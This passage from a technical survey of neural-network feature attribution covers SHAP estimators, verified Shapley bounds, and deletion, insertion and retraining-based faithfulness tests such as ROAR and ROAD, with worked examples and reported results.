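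A real explainer is imperfect, and Chen and colleagues note that its scores vary between training runs. This error is harder to notice than sampling noise, because running the same explainer twice gives the same scores. Running the network more times at explanation time doesn't reduce the error unless the user switches to another estimator. If the value function comes from a surrogate for the conditional expectation, the surrogate's error adds to the explainer's.

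The explainer's raw scores may also have the wrong sum, so the software divides the difference equally among the features. Suppose the exact scores are $(3.5,2.5)$ and the explainer outputs $(2,3)$. The correction gives $(2.5,3.5)$, which has the correct sum of 6 but still ranks the features in the wrong order.

According to Stiller and colleagues, later versions use a vision transformer as the explainer. Their OperatorSHAP extends the idea to neural operators, whose inputs can be on grids of different sizes. Its explainer outputs a density over the whole physical field, and integrating the density over a region gives that region's score. The same explainer can therefore handle both 64 regions and 1,024.

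On the Burgers equation, OperatorSHAP's scores had correlations of 0.995, 0.985 and 0.900 with the reference for 64, 256 and 1,024 regions. The reference was an estimate from 300,000 runs. KernelSHAP was slightly better at 64 regions but much worse at 1,024, where integrated gradients did best with 0.958. Because training also requires runs, OperatorSHAP saves computation only after about 11,000 to 370,000 explanations. It is therefore better suited to a deployed system that explains every prediction than to a researcher who wants to examine a few hundred images.

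### Proven bounds on exact scores

*Verified SHAP* calculates an interval that provably contains the exact Shapley value and narrows it until the user stops the process or the upper and lower bounds meet. It uses methods from neural network verification, which proves facts about a network's output for whole ranges of inputs.

The algorithm divides the coalitions into branches, each of which fixes some features as kept or removed and leaves the others undecided. For example, a neuron might calculate $2m_1-3m_2$, where $m_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed. With both features undecided, the result lies between −3 and 2. In the branch that keeps feature 2, it lies between −3 and −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns that whole range into 0, so the algorithm doesn't need to test feature 1 separately. It repeats such calculations through every layer to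 bound a feature's marginal contribution in each branch.

The bounds on the score are weighted averages of these limits. Splitting on a feature $j$ gives two branches of weight ½, because $j$ enters before feature $i$ in half of all orders. If $i$ contributes between 0.2 and 0.4 in one branch and exactly 0.5 in the other, its score lies between 0.35 and 0.45. The algorithm then splits the first branch further.

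The table shows median times per input for fully connected networks. "Within 10%" means that every score differs from the midpoint of its interval by at most 10% of the network's output. The time limit was ten minutes.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Within 10% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 | one of 8 neurons | 17 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | three of 64 | 127 s | 133 s |
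| Auto | 25 | two of 32 | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | two of 32 | 49 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | two of 32 | 269 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | two of 32 | 13 s | not reached |

Running time depends on more than the number of features. On three other datasets with 28 to 58 features, the algorithm found no tight bounds. On the mushroom data, running time grew only linearly with the number of parameters, in tests with up to 32,768 hidden neurons.

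For a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, the algorithm computed exact scores for an 8×8 grid of superpixels in 34 seconds, because the output was constant across many of the $2^{64}$ coalitions. The baseline was zero, so many of the empty superpixels around the digit probably already matched it, and removing them would not change the output. The network has roughly 180,000 parameters, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50, so this result is still far from exact scores for typical image classifiers.

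With exact scores, researchers can also check the estimators. LeverageSHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP on these small networks, as in earlier tests on easier problems. Verification can even be faster than estimation when very high accuracy is needed. On the mushroom data, 100 repetitions of KernelSHAP took 346 seconds and still did not match the precision of the proven scores.

### How far exact scores can move

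Exact scores can still change when the input or the model changes slightly. Lin and colleagues prove limits on these changes for a model whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs and never exceeds $B$ in absolute value. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|_2\le g\cdot h\cdot\|x-x'\|_2.$$

| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal removal | $g=L$ |
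| Conditional removal | $g=L+2BM$ |
| Shapley value, Banzhaf value or occlusion | $h=2\sqrt d$ |
| RISE | $h=\sqrt d$ |

The factor $h$ depends on whether a method averages values or differences between values. If no coalition's value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, a marginal contribution changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, because it is the difference of two values. An average of marginal contributions also changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a vector of $d$ such averages changes by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in Euclidean norm. RISE averages the values themselves, which halves this bound.

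Conditional removal has a larger $g$ because a change to the kept features also changes the distribution of the replacements. The constant $M$ limits how quickly that distribution can change. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.8, the paper's formula gives $M\approx1.05$. With $L=B=1$, $g$ rises from 1 to about 3.1, or to about 11 at a correlation of 0.99.

For two models $f$ and $f'$ and the same input, the limit is

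$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2\le h\cdot\max_z|f(z)-f'(z)|.$$

Conditional removal has the advantage here because the maximum covers only realistic inputs $z$, whereas under baseline or marginal removal it covers all possible inputs. This helps explain how fine-tuning could keep a census model's dependence on sex from showing up in marginal scores but not in conditional ones.

The limits are loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an engineer compresses an image network and no probability changes by more than 0.01. Each of the 196 patch scores could still change by 0.02, which is about four times the largest possible average score. A second bound uses the combined change over all coalitions and separates the summaries better. For 196 features, its factor is about 0.10 for the Shapley value and 14 for occlusion. The Shapley value averages over many coalitions, so scattered changes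 partly cancel, whereas occlusion depends on only 197 coalitions.

In experiments on wine data and handwritten digits, Shapley scores were more stable under small input changes when the network had been trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce $L$. However, more stable scores are not necessarily more accurate. A score of zero for every feature would be perfectly stable, and if a network's output changes sharply near an input, accurate scores may have to change too.

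Later work has extended these results in different directions:

- *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) applies the bounds for model changes to partial dependence, the average output as a function of chosen features.
- *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) studies the set of top-scoring features instead of the scores. It measures what share of changes of up to $r$ features leaves the prediction the same. A stricter test requires every such change to preserve the prediction, and a LIME explanation of a vision transformer passed it only up to $r=2$.
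- *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves guarantees against attacks on the explanation, but only for systems that combine a model's predictions on random subsets of $k$ features.

### Separating noise from a poor definition

Suppose a heat map gives a high score to an empty patch of sky. The user can rerun the estimator with four times as many coalitions and several random seeds. If the score varies widely between seeds and the variation roughly halves with the larger sample, much of the problem is sampling noise, which more computation will reduce. With marginal removal, it also helps to increase the number of reference inputs, because averaging over too few adds noise that extra coalitions cannot remove.

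If the score settles at a high value, more sampling will make it more precise but won't show why it is high. The network may really depend on the sky, or the high score may come from the baseline, the division into patches, or the way the Shapley value shares interactions. In the product example, feature 1 scored −2 with one baseline and 3 with another. If the baseline behind the −2 was the wrong one, neither infinite sampling nor a proof that the score is exactly −2 would fix that.

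Convergence is worth checking before comparing baselines or groupings, because noise between two runs can look like an effect of changing the baseline or grouping. A trained explainer needs a different check, such as comparing its scores on a sample of inputs with well-converged KernelSHAP estimates that use the same value function.

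## Deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness

Attribution scores can accurately estimate the quantity a method defines and still poorly reflect what the network's output depends on. The degree to which they reflect this is called faithfulness, and it needs a separate test. Sarpong and Commey contrast faithfulness with what a person would do given the same input, and note that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent.

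Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what people expect to see. If a network recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a map that highlights the watermark is faithful but implausible. Overlap with hand-drawn object outlines mostly measures plausibility. Faithfulness also differs from stability, because misleading scores can be stable.

Even then, "faithful" is ambiguous until someone specifies which input changes the scores should describe. As in the income example, a score can accurately predict the effect of a large change but be uninformative about a small one. Similarly, a heat map can correctly predict the effect of removing one patch but mispredict the effect of removing ten.

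### The two curves

The most common tests remove or restore features in order of their scores. Let $T_k$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features. The deletion test starts from the full input, removes the features from the highest score to the lowest, and records $v(N\setminus T_k)$ after each step. The insertion test starts from an input with everything removed, restores the features in the same order, and records $v(T_k)$. The areas under the two curves are

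$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}v(N\setminus T_k),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}v(T_k).$$

A good ranking should have a small deletion area, because the output falls quickly, and a large insertion area, because the output recovers quickly. The output is usually the probability of the predicted class. An older name for the deletion test is pixel flipping. For large images, researchers change many pixels at once. Kavak and Wachinger, for example, use 100 steps for 50,176 pixels.

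Research on text more often uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{Comp}(k)=v(N)-v(N\setminus T_k),\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(k)=v(N)-v(T_k).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in $v$ from removing the top $k$ features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those features, so lower is better, despite the name. Hase and colleagues average each measure over several values of $k$. The averages over every $k$ from 1 to $d$ contain the same information as the areas, since $\mathrm{Del}$ equals $v(N)$ minus the average comprehensiveness and $\mathrm{Ins}$ equals $v(N)$ minus the average sufficiency.

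The direction of removal is worth checking before comparing published results. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a formula for deletion that removes the *lowest*-scoring features first. Removing the lowest $d-k$ features leaves $T_k$, so if deletion and insertion use the same fill, this curve is the insertion curve in reverse and adds no information. Deletion usually uses zeros and insertion a blurred image, and this difference in fill makes them separate tests.

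### An image with two goldfish

The two tests can disagree even for a simple model and a single removal rule. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish. Features 1 and 2 are the head and tail of one fish, and features 3 and 4 are the head and tail of the other. The network outputs 1 if both features of at least one fish are present and 0 otherwise.

One explanation ranks the features fish by fish, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Another ranks the heads first, in the order 1, 3, 2, 4.

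| Ranking and test | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish by fish, deletion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heads first, deletion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fish by fish, insertion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Heads first, insertion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The heads-first ranking does better on deletion because removing both heads leaves neither fish intact, but the fish-by-fish ranking does better on insertion because restoring one whole fish is enough to recover the model's output. At $k=2$, the fish-by-fish ranking has the best possible sufficiency (0) and the worst possible comprehensiveness (0), while the heads-first ranking scores 1 on both, which is the worst possible sufficiency and the best possible comprehensiveness.

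Some studies combine the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. The difference here is 0.25 for both rankings, which hides the disagreement. The exact Shapley values are ¼ for every feature, so their result on either test depends only on how the software breaks ties.

The tests also ignore the size of the scores. Scores of $(0.4,0.3,0.2,0.1)$ and $(0.97,0.02,0.009,0.001)$ produce the same curves, although they give very different impressions of how much the first feature matters.

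### Infidelity and correlation

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does use the size of the scores. It subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and compares the predicted fall in output with the actual one:

$$\mathrm{Infid}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big].$$

In this formula, $\phi_i$ is an effect per unit of change in feature $i$. Removal-based scores are already in units of output, so the corresponding error for random sets $S$ of removed features is

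$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\big(v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The best scores depend on the distribution of $S$. In the goldfish example, removing any single feature leaves one whole fish, so if $S$ always contains one feature, scores of zero are perfect. If $S$ is a random pair, the output falls by 1 for four of the six pairs, and the best scores are ⅓ each, with an error of 2/9. The Shapley values, which are ¼ each, are not the best scores for either distribution.

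Other researchers remove random sets of input values and calculate the correlation between each set's summed scores and the resulting fall in output. Kavak and Wachinger do this with 100 random sets, each containing about 5% of the input values. Names for this measure include faithfulness correlation and μ-fidelity. It depends on the relative sizes of the scores but not on their overall scale.

Sarpong and Commey mention another criterion, which checks whether the scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, but exact Shapley values always pass it.

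### The circularity argument

Removal-based methods and deletion tests both remove features and record the output, which gives some methods an advantage that has little to do with how well they explain the network. Occlusion, for example, scores each patch by how much the output falls when that patch is removed, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. If the deletion test uses the same patches and the same fill, it first removes the patch whose removal lowers the output most, so no other ranking can do better at that step. This is true even if the output fell because of the sharp edges of a grey square rather than the loss of the patch's content.

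A network's reaction to masks can therefore affect the explanation and the test in the same way. If black squares make a network predict "maze", the patches whose removal triggers that prediction get high scores. Removing them in the test then lowers the probability of the original class, so the explanation appears faithful. In the extreme case, almost any mask changes the prediction, as with the ResNet on which random explanations did as well as LIME's.

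*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used pixel flipping to compare attribution methods, including a random-noise map, and attributed the fall in the model's output partly to isolated pixels and partly to lost information. A method that produces scattered scores can therefore lower the output quickly without finding the most informative pixels. The shape of the mask can also leak information, since deleting every pixel of a goldfish leaves a hole with the goldfish's outline.

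The simplest precaution is to use a different fill in the test than in the attribution method. Kavak and Wachinger replace pixels with the dataset's mean colour because the standard integrated-gradients explanations in their comparison use a black baseline. The test and the method then no longer share the same fill, but an image with mean-coloured gaps is still unlike the training data.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the shared operation may matter. It benchmarks explanations of segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, using three networks and two collections of labelled photographs. The deletion test replaces the top-scoring 20% of an object's pixels with a mean value and measures the relative fall in the average class probability inside the object. The insertion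 test restores the same pixels to a uniform mean-value image.

Region occlusion did best on deletion and worst on insertion. Its insertion gain was 0.097 on one collection and 0.031 on the other, compared with 0.281 and 0.123 for a method based on pooled gradients, which did best on insertion. Region occlusion scores each region by the fall in the same average probability that the deletion test measures, so its good deletion result follows partly from how it computes scores.

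Sakib and colleagues observe that insertion tends to favour broader maps and decline to use it as the only criterion. This caution is reasonable, but it applies to deletion too. They describe a shift towards region occlusion as a shift towards "intervention-validated faithfulness", but it may partly be towards the operation that the test uses.

### Rankings that change with the fill

The circularity argument matters in practice because the fill can change which method wins. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated it with several kinds of fill: noise, a constant value, local averages or shuffled pixels, and images that keep part of the original's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one fill to another, and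 it was also unstable for a vision transformer.

Even for linear models, the best feature ranking can provably depend on how features are removed. For example, take $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2$ at the input $(1,5)$, with features ranked by how much removing them changes the output. Replacing feature 1 with zero changes the output by 3, and replacing feature 2 with zero changes it by 5, so feature 2 should come first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 on average for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2, so feature 1 should come first. In general, replacing features with zero favours methods that rank them by weight times value, which here include occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients. Adding noise favours methods that rank by weight alone, such as the plain gradient. Evaluation studies use added noise, although it arguably barely removes a feature.

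The insertion test gave much steadier rankings across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues do not regard this as a reason to trust it. They compared the network's internal activations on partly filled images with those on ordinary ones, and found that insertion accumulates 80% of its area on images that are far off-distribution. Deletion accumulates most of its area on images whose activations are still fairly normal, because the output is highest while most of the image is intact. The stable insertion rankings may therefore mostly reflect how quickly each method restores a recognisable image.

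None of the fills tested both removed information and kept the image close to the training data. With most fills, the network made a confident prediction even when the fill covered the whole image. The proposed alternative is an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer has activations of zero. It improves the trade-off, but each network needs its own fill, which makes results harder to compare between networks.

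The order of removal also affects the results. In *Decoupling pixel flipping and occlusion strategy for consistent XAI benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the fill. To address this, they run the test in both orders and subtract the area under the curve for removing the most influential features first from the area for removing the least influential first. Picard and colleagues tested this combined measure on more methods and fills, and found that the rankings still did not fully agree.

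Reporting only the area under a curve can also hide the curve's shape. In one comparison, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled removed pixels by simple in-painting. Integrated gradients lowered the output fastest at first, but its curve then levelled off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network. The top-ranked pixels may therefore be those that most easily disrupt the network rather than those that show the object.

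### Comparisons under one stated rule

Deletion tests are still useful despite these results. A test with a stated fill shows which ranking lowers the output fastest when pixels are replaced in that way. This is directly useful if the deployed network will face similar gaps, such as those from dead sensors or a dirty lens. For other purposes, using the same fill at least puts every method through the same procedure. However, the network's reaction to the masks does not cancel out exactly when methods are compared, because different rankings produce masks of different shapes.

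Rankings can also agree across fills. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) compared ten sets of attributions for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with separate results for black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. For the predicted class, the deletion test ranked the ten sets in the same order with all three fills, except that two neighbours with nearly equal areas swapped places. The insertion ranking also changed by only one swap of neighbours.

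This is good evidence that the choice among those three fills hardly affected that comparison. It doesn't contradict Picard and colleagues, who used a wider range of fills, including noise and shuffled pixels, and a different selection of methods. A ranking that holds under several quite different fills is unlikely to depend on a match with any one of them, but it may still depend on an effect that all of them have on the network.

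Many studies show only that a method beats a random order. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, tested attributions for a network that predicts grocery sales, using a random sample of 30 of the 174,685 product series. The attributed order beat a random one by 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion, both statistically significant. Kechyn concludes that the attributions reflect genuine model behaviour. The result shows that they contain some information about how the forecast responds to masking, but a fairly crude explanation could also beat a random order. The effect varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44, so an individual forecast's explanation could be much better or worse than average.

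### Optimising the test score

Researchers can design explanations to do well on a test once their field accepts it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how an explanation ranks the words, so a text of $L$ words has at most $L!$ possible results, and an exhaustive search would find the best one. For longer texts, the paper uses beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings at each step.

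A single ranking may not contain the best set of every size. Suppose feature 1 is the best single feature, with an output of 0.5, while features 2 and 3 together give 1 and every other pair gives 0.5. The best pair then leaves out feature 1. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest insertion area contains the best set of every size if each of those sets contains the smaller ones, which is not the case here. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce rankings with a large insertion area.

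*Learn to Rank* trains an explainer on both curves. Sorting is an obstacle, because a small change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or makes it jump, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The method therefore works with approximate rankings:

1. The explainer produces a heat map, and the software averages it over a grid of regions.
2. A soft version of sorting gives each region a partial membership in every rank.
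3. The software turns these memberships into soft masks and blends the image with the fill.
4. The frozen classifier processes the blended images, and training adjusts the explainer to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area.

Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could lead the explainer to use artefacts that target weaknesses of the classifier, so they use regions at least 8 pixels wide, vary the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks. On ViT-B/16, the explainer reached a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611. Three further optimisation steps on each test image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649, the best results in the comparison. The strongest competing method, which removes random subsets of tokens, reached 0.142 and 0.638.

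They acknowledge that the two areas are only "proxy measures" of explanation quality. They also tested the explainer without the extra steps on two other measures. It did best on ROAD, which fills each removed region from its surroundings and adds noise, so that the shape of the mask reveals less. On a measure that also takes the size of the scores into account, it came second to a method that optimises each image separately. These checks make it less likely that the explainer exploits one particular fill, but both measures remove parts of the image and so share the basic weakness of the original tests.

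Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, search for a good order separately for each image. The standard greedy search repeatedly adds the region that most increases

$$G(S)=v(S)+\big(1-v(N\setminus S)\big),$$

which rewards sets that are sufficient when kept and damaging when removed. It tries every remaining region at each step. PhaseWin saves time by setting aside regions that made little difference in an earlier round. With 50 regions per image, it needed 872 runs of the model on average, compared with 1,736 for greedy search.

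The table shows results for the image model CLIP ViT-L/14 on correctly classified photographs.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μ-fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 |

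The search methods do far better than the others on the deletion and insertion curves, which they optimise. The gradient methods do worst on both curves but best on μ-fidelity. Part of the reason may be that μ-fidelity depends on the size of the scores, while a search produces only an order, which then has to be converted into scores. Even so, anyone who calls one of these methods "more faithful" should say which test they mean.

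According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion area shows that the kept pixels are sufficient for a confident prediction along that particular sequence of images. A map that marks only a small, distinctive part of an object can therefore be faithful in this sense. But the network may not have relied on the same pixels in the full image. In the goldfish example, either fish is sufficient, and $G$ has the same value for one whole fish as for the two heads, so the search would have to choose arbitrarily.

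The network may also process a partial image differently from the full image and still reach the same output. Output curves alone can't detect this difference, so *Beyond Output Faithfulness* optimises the insertion curve and then examines the hidden computation behind the score.

### Controlling how much text remains

In language models, a method can score better on a faithfulness test only because it leaves more words in place. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness to attribution scores between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score $s_i$, rather than keeping the top $k$ tokens, and replaces the embeddings of the others with zeros. Soft-NC removes each token with probability $s_i$.

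Both tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $\Delta$ be this distance after the random removal and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,\Delta_0-\Delta)}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0},$$

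where each test uses its own kind of removal to calculate $\Delta$. Higher values are better for both.

The sufficiency test keeps more tokens when a method's scores are larger on average, which makes the original output easier to preserve. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the test kept an average of 80 tokens with random scores, which reached a Soft-NS of 0.132. It kept only 18 to 20 tokens with three gradient-based methods, which reached between 0.086 and 0.089. The random scores appeared more faithful mainly because the test left more of the review in place.

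Huang and Chan correct this by making every method keep the same expected share of tokens, $\pi$:

1. Choose a target share $\pi$.
2. Replace each score $s_i$ with $s_i^\alpha$, choosing $\alpha$ so that the average of the new scores equals $\pi$.
3. Draw 15 random sets of tokens using the new scores as probabilities, and average the results.
4. Repeat for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

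For example, the scores $(0.81,0.09,0.09,0.01)$ have an average of 0.25. If the target is 0.4, setting $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives $(0.9,0.3,0.3,0.1)$, which averages 0.4 and keeps the same order. In the comprehensiveness test, $\pi$ is the expected share of tokens removed, so every method changes the same amount of text there too.

One study compared nine sets of scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using two collections of film reviews, yes/no questions about passages, questions about stories, and biographies. With the amount of text controlled, random scores had the lowest average on the sufficiency test for both models. A random control should rank lowest, so this result is good evidence that the correction works.

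The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because on each model random scores had a higher average than at least two established methods. On Llama, they beat raw attention and value zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking out a token's representation inside the model. In the curves for one set of film reviews, most methods did better than random scores on sufficiency only when at least half of the tokens remained. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods rank the most important tokens badly.

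Huang and Chan's gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, while no method clearly dominated on sufficiency. Its lead on Llama depends heavily on the yes/no questions, without which its average would fall to fourth place. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on those questions, compared with below 1 on the other four datasets. Soft-NC, the comprehensiveness score, can exceed 1 when removing some tokens changes the output more than removing all of them. Huang and Chan also chose how many network layers Grad-ELLM uses based on its results on the same test, which gives it a further advantage.

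One variant of the test reuses the attention weights from the original text, so removing a token cannot shift the model's attention to other tokens. Several methods consistently did better than raw attention in this variant. It separates the effect of losing a token's content from the effect of the model adjusting to the token's absence, and a user may reasonably care about either.

Having two methods remove the same number of tokens eliminates one unfair advantage, but the model may still respond to the gaps differently from how it responds to ordinary sentences. Although the scores act as probabilities, each random draw still blanks out whole tokens, and Hase and colleagues found zero vectors to be among the more damaging ways to remove words. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered representations may differ from any natural text.

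## Testing faithfulness by retraining and by known answers

A network's reaction to unfamiliar gaps distorts deletion tests. One way around this is to train a new network on the masked inputs, so that the gaps become familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced such a test, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Calculate an attribution map for every training and test image.
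2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images, and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
4. Repeat for shares from 10% to 90%, with five training runs for each.

The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

The ROAR experiments tested 18 variants of gradient-based methods, but not SHAP or occlusion, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101. In the control, with a random 90% of the pixels replaced, a retrained network still classified 63.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.7% for complete images. Without retraining, accuracy on these masked images was 0.5%. Most of that drop therefore came from the masked images being unfamiliar to the original network, since they still held enough information for a retrained network to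 use.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did no better than random rankings, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

### Information in the data and use by the network

Retraining produces a different network from the one the attribution explains. Suppose features 1 and 2 both equal a yes/no label, and feature 3 is noise. The original network uses only feature 1. The table shows accuracy after removing one or two features by setting them to zero. When feature 1 is removed, the original network always answers "no".

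| Order of removal | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 50%, 50% | 100%, 50% |

The first order puts the feature the network uses at the top and the second puts it at the bottom, but ROAR gives both the same score. It gives a better score to the third order, which ranks an unused copy above the noise. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) likewise object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a retrained model can switch to another feature and make a correct attribution look wrong.

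Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a loss, and recommend looking for a sudden fall in accuracy at higher removal levels. They also argue that when accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. In the third row, however, accuracy falls after the removal of a feature that the original network ignores.

Their own validation experiment has a related problem. They generated 16 features by the rule

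$$x=\frac{az}{10}+d\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $a$ is non-zero for only four features. The other 12 contain only the shared noise $\eta$ and a little noise of their own. Removing these 12 first quickly lowered the accuracy of a fitted linear model, while retrained models kept their accuracy until the four informative features began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded the worst possible ranking.

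But a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other features. For example, if $x_1=z+10\eta$ and $x_2=10\eta$, then $x_1-x_2$ recovers $z$, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about the label. The fall without retraining therefore probably occurred because the fitted model really did depend on the 12 features. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which is useful for studying a dataset but can differ from what a particular network uses.

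### When the shape of the mask gives away the class

The information that ROAR measures can come from where pixels were removed rather than from the pixels that remain. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution map marks the object, so ROAR erases it and leaves a hole on the same side, and the retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position.

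They separate the two sources with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after removal and filling. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third is the part of that shape information that the filled image does not reveal. If the two sides are equally likely and the test erases the object completely, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. A constant fill leaves the mask plainly visible, so the third term is 0 and the filled image still contains the whole bit. If the fill concealed the mask perfectly, the third term would be 1 bit and the filled image would contain none of this information.

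Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one given the complete images.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes removed pixels harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are also missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by their smoothness.

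ROAD also drops the retraining step. With a constant fill, the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of only 0.15 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first. With ROAD's fill, the correlation was 0.84, so retraining made little difference to the rankings. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

The new fill also raised the agreement between the test that removes high-scoring pixels first and the test that removes low-scoring pixels first, from about 0 to about 0.6. This is weaker evidence, because two tests can share a bias, and a method may be better at finding unimportant pixels than important ones. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

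### Blurring improves the score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAD does not remove. They first compared two kinds of random mask on photographs of birds. When half of each image was removed, a retrained network was 71% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate if they formed one rectangle. Neither mask used information about a network, but the rectangle would get a far better ROAR score.

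They then blurred the attribution maps without using the image or the network. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because the blurred map is computed only from the original map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though many of the differences were small.

This bias makes the results for Shapley and masking methods hard to interpret. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy did not fall for DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Extremal perturbations, a method that searches for an influential mask, did much better. But that method produces smooth maps, and smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its score to a similar level.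 DeepSHAP may have found the wrong pixels, or it may have found the right ones in a pattern too scattered to score well on ROAR.

### Shifting images instead of erasing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that a pixel keeps all its information until the test erases it. Suppose two images differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. Attributions of $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ then get the same ROAR result, because accuracy falls only once both pixels are gone. GOAR removes information gradually:

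1. Subtract a multiple of the attribution map from the image.
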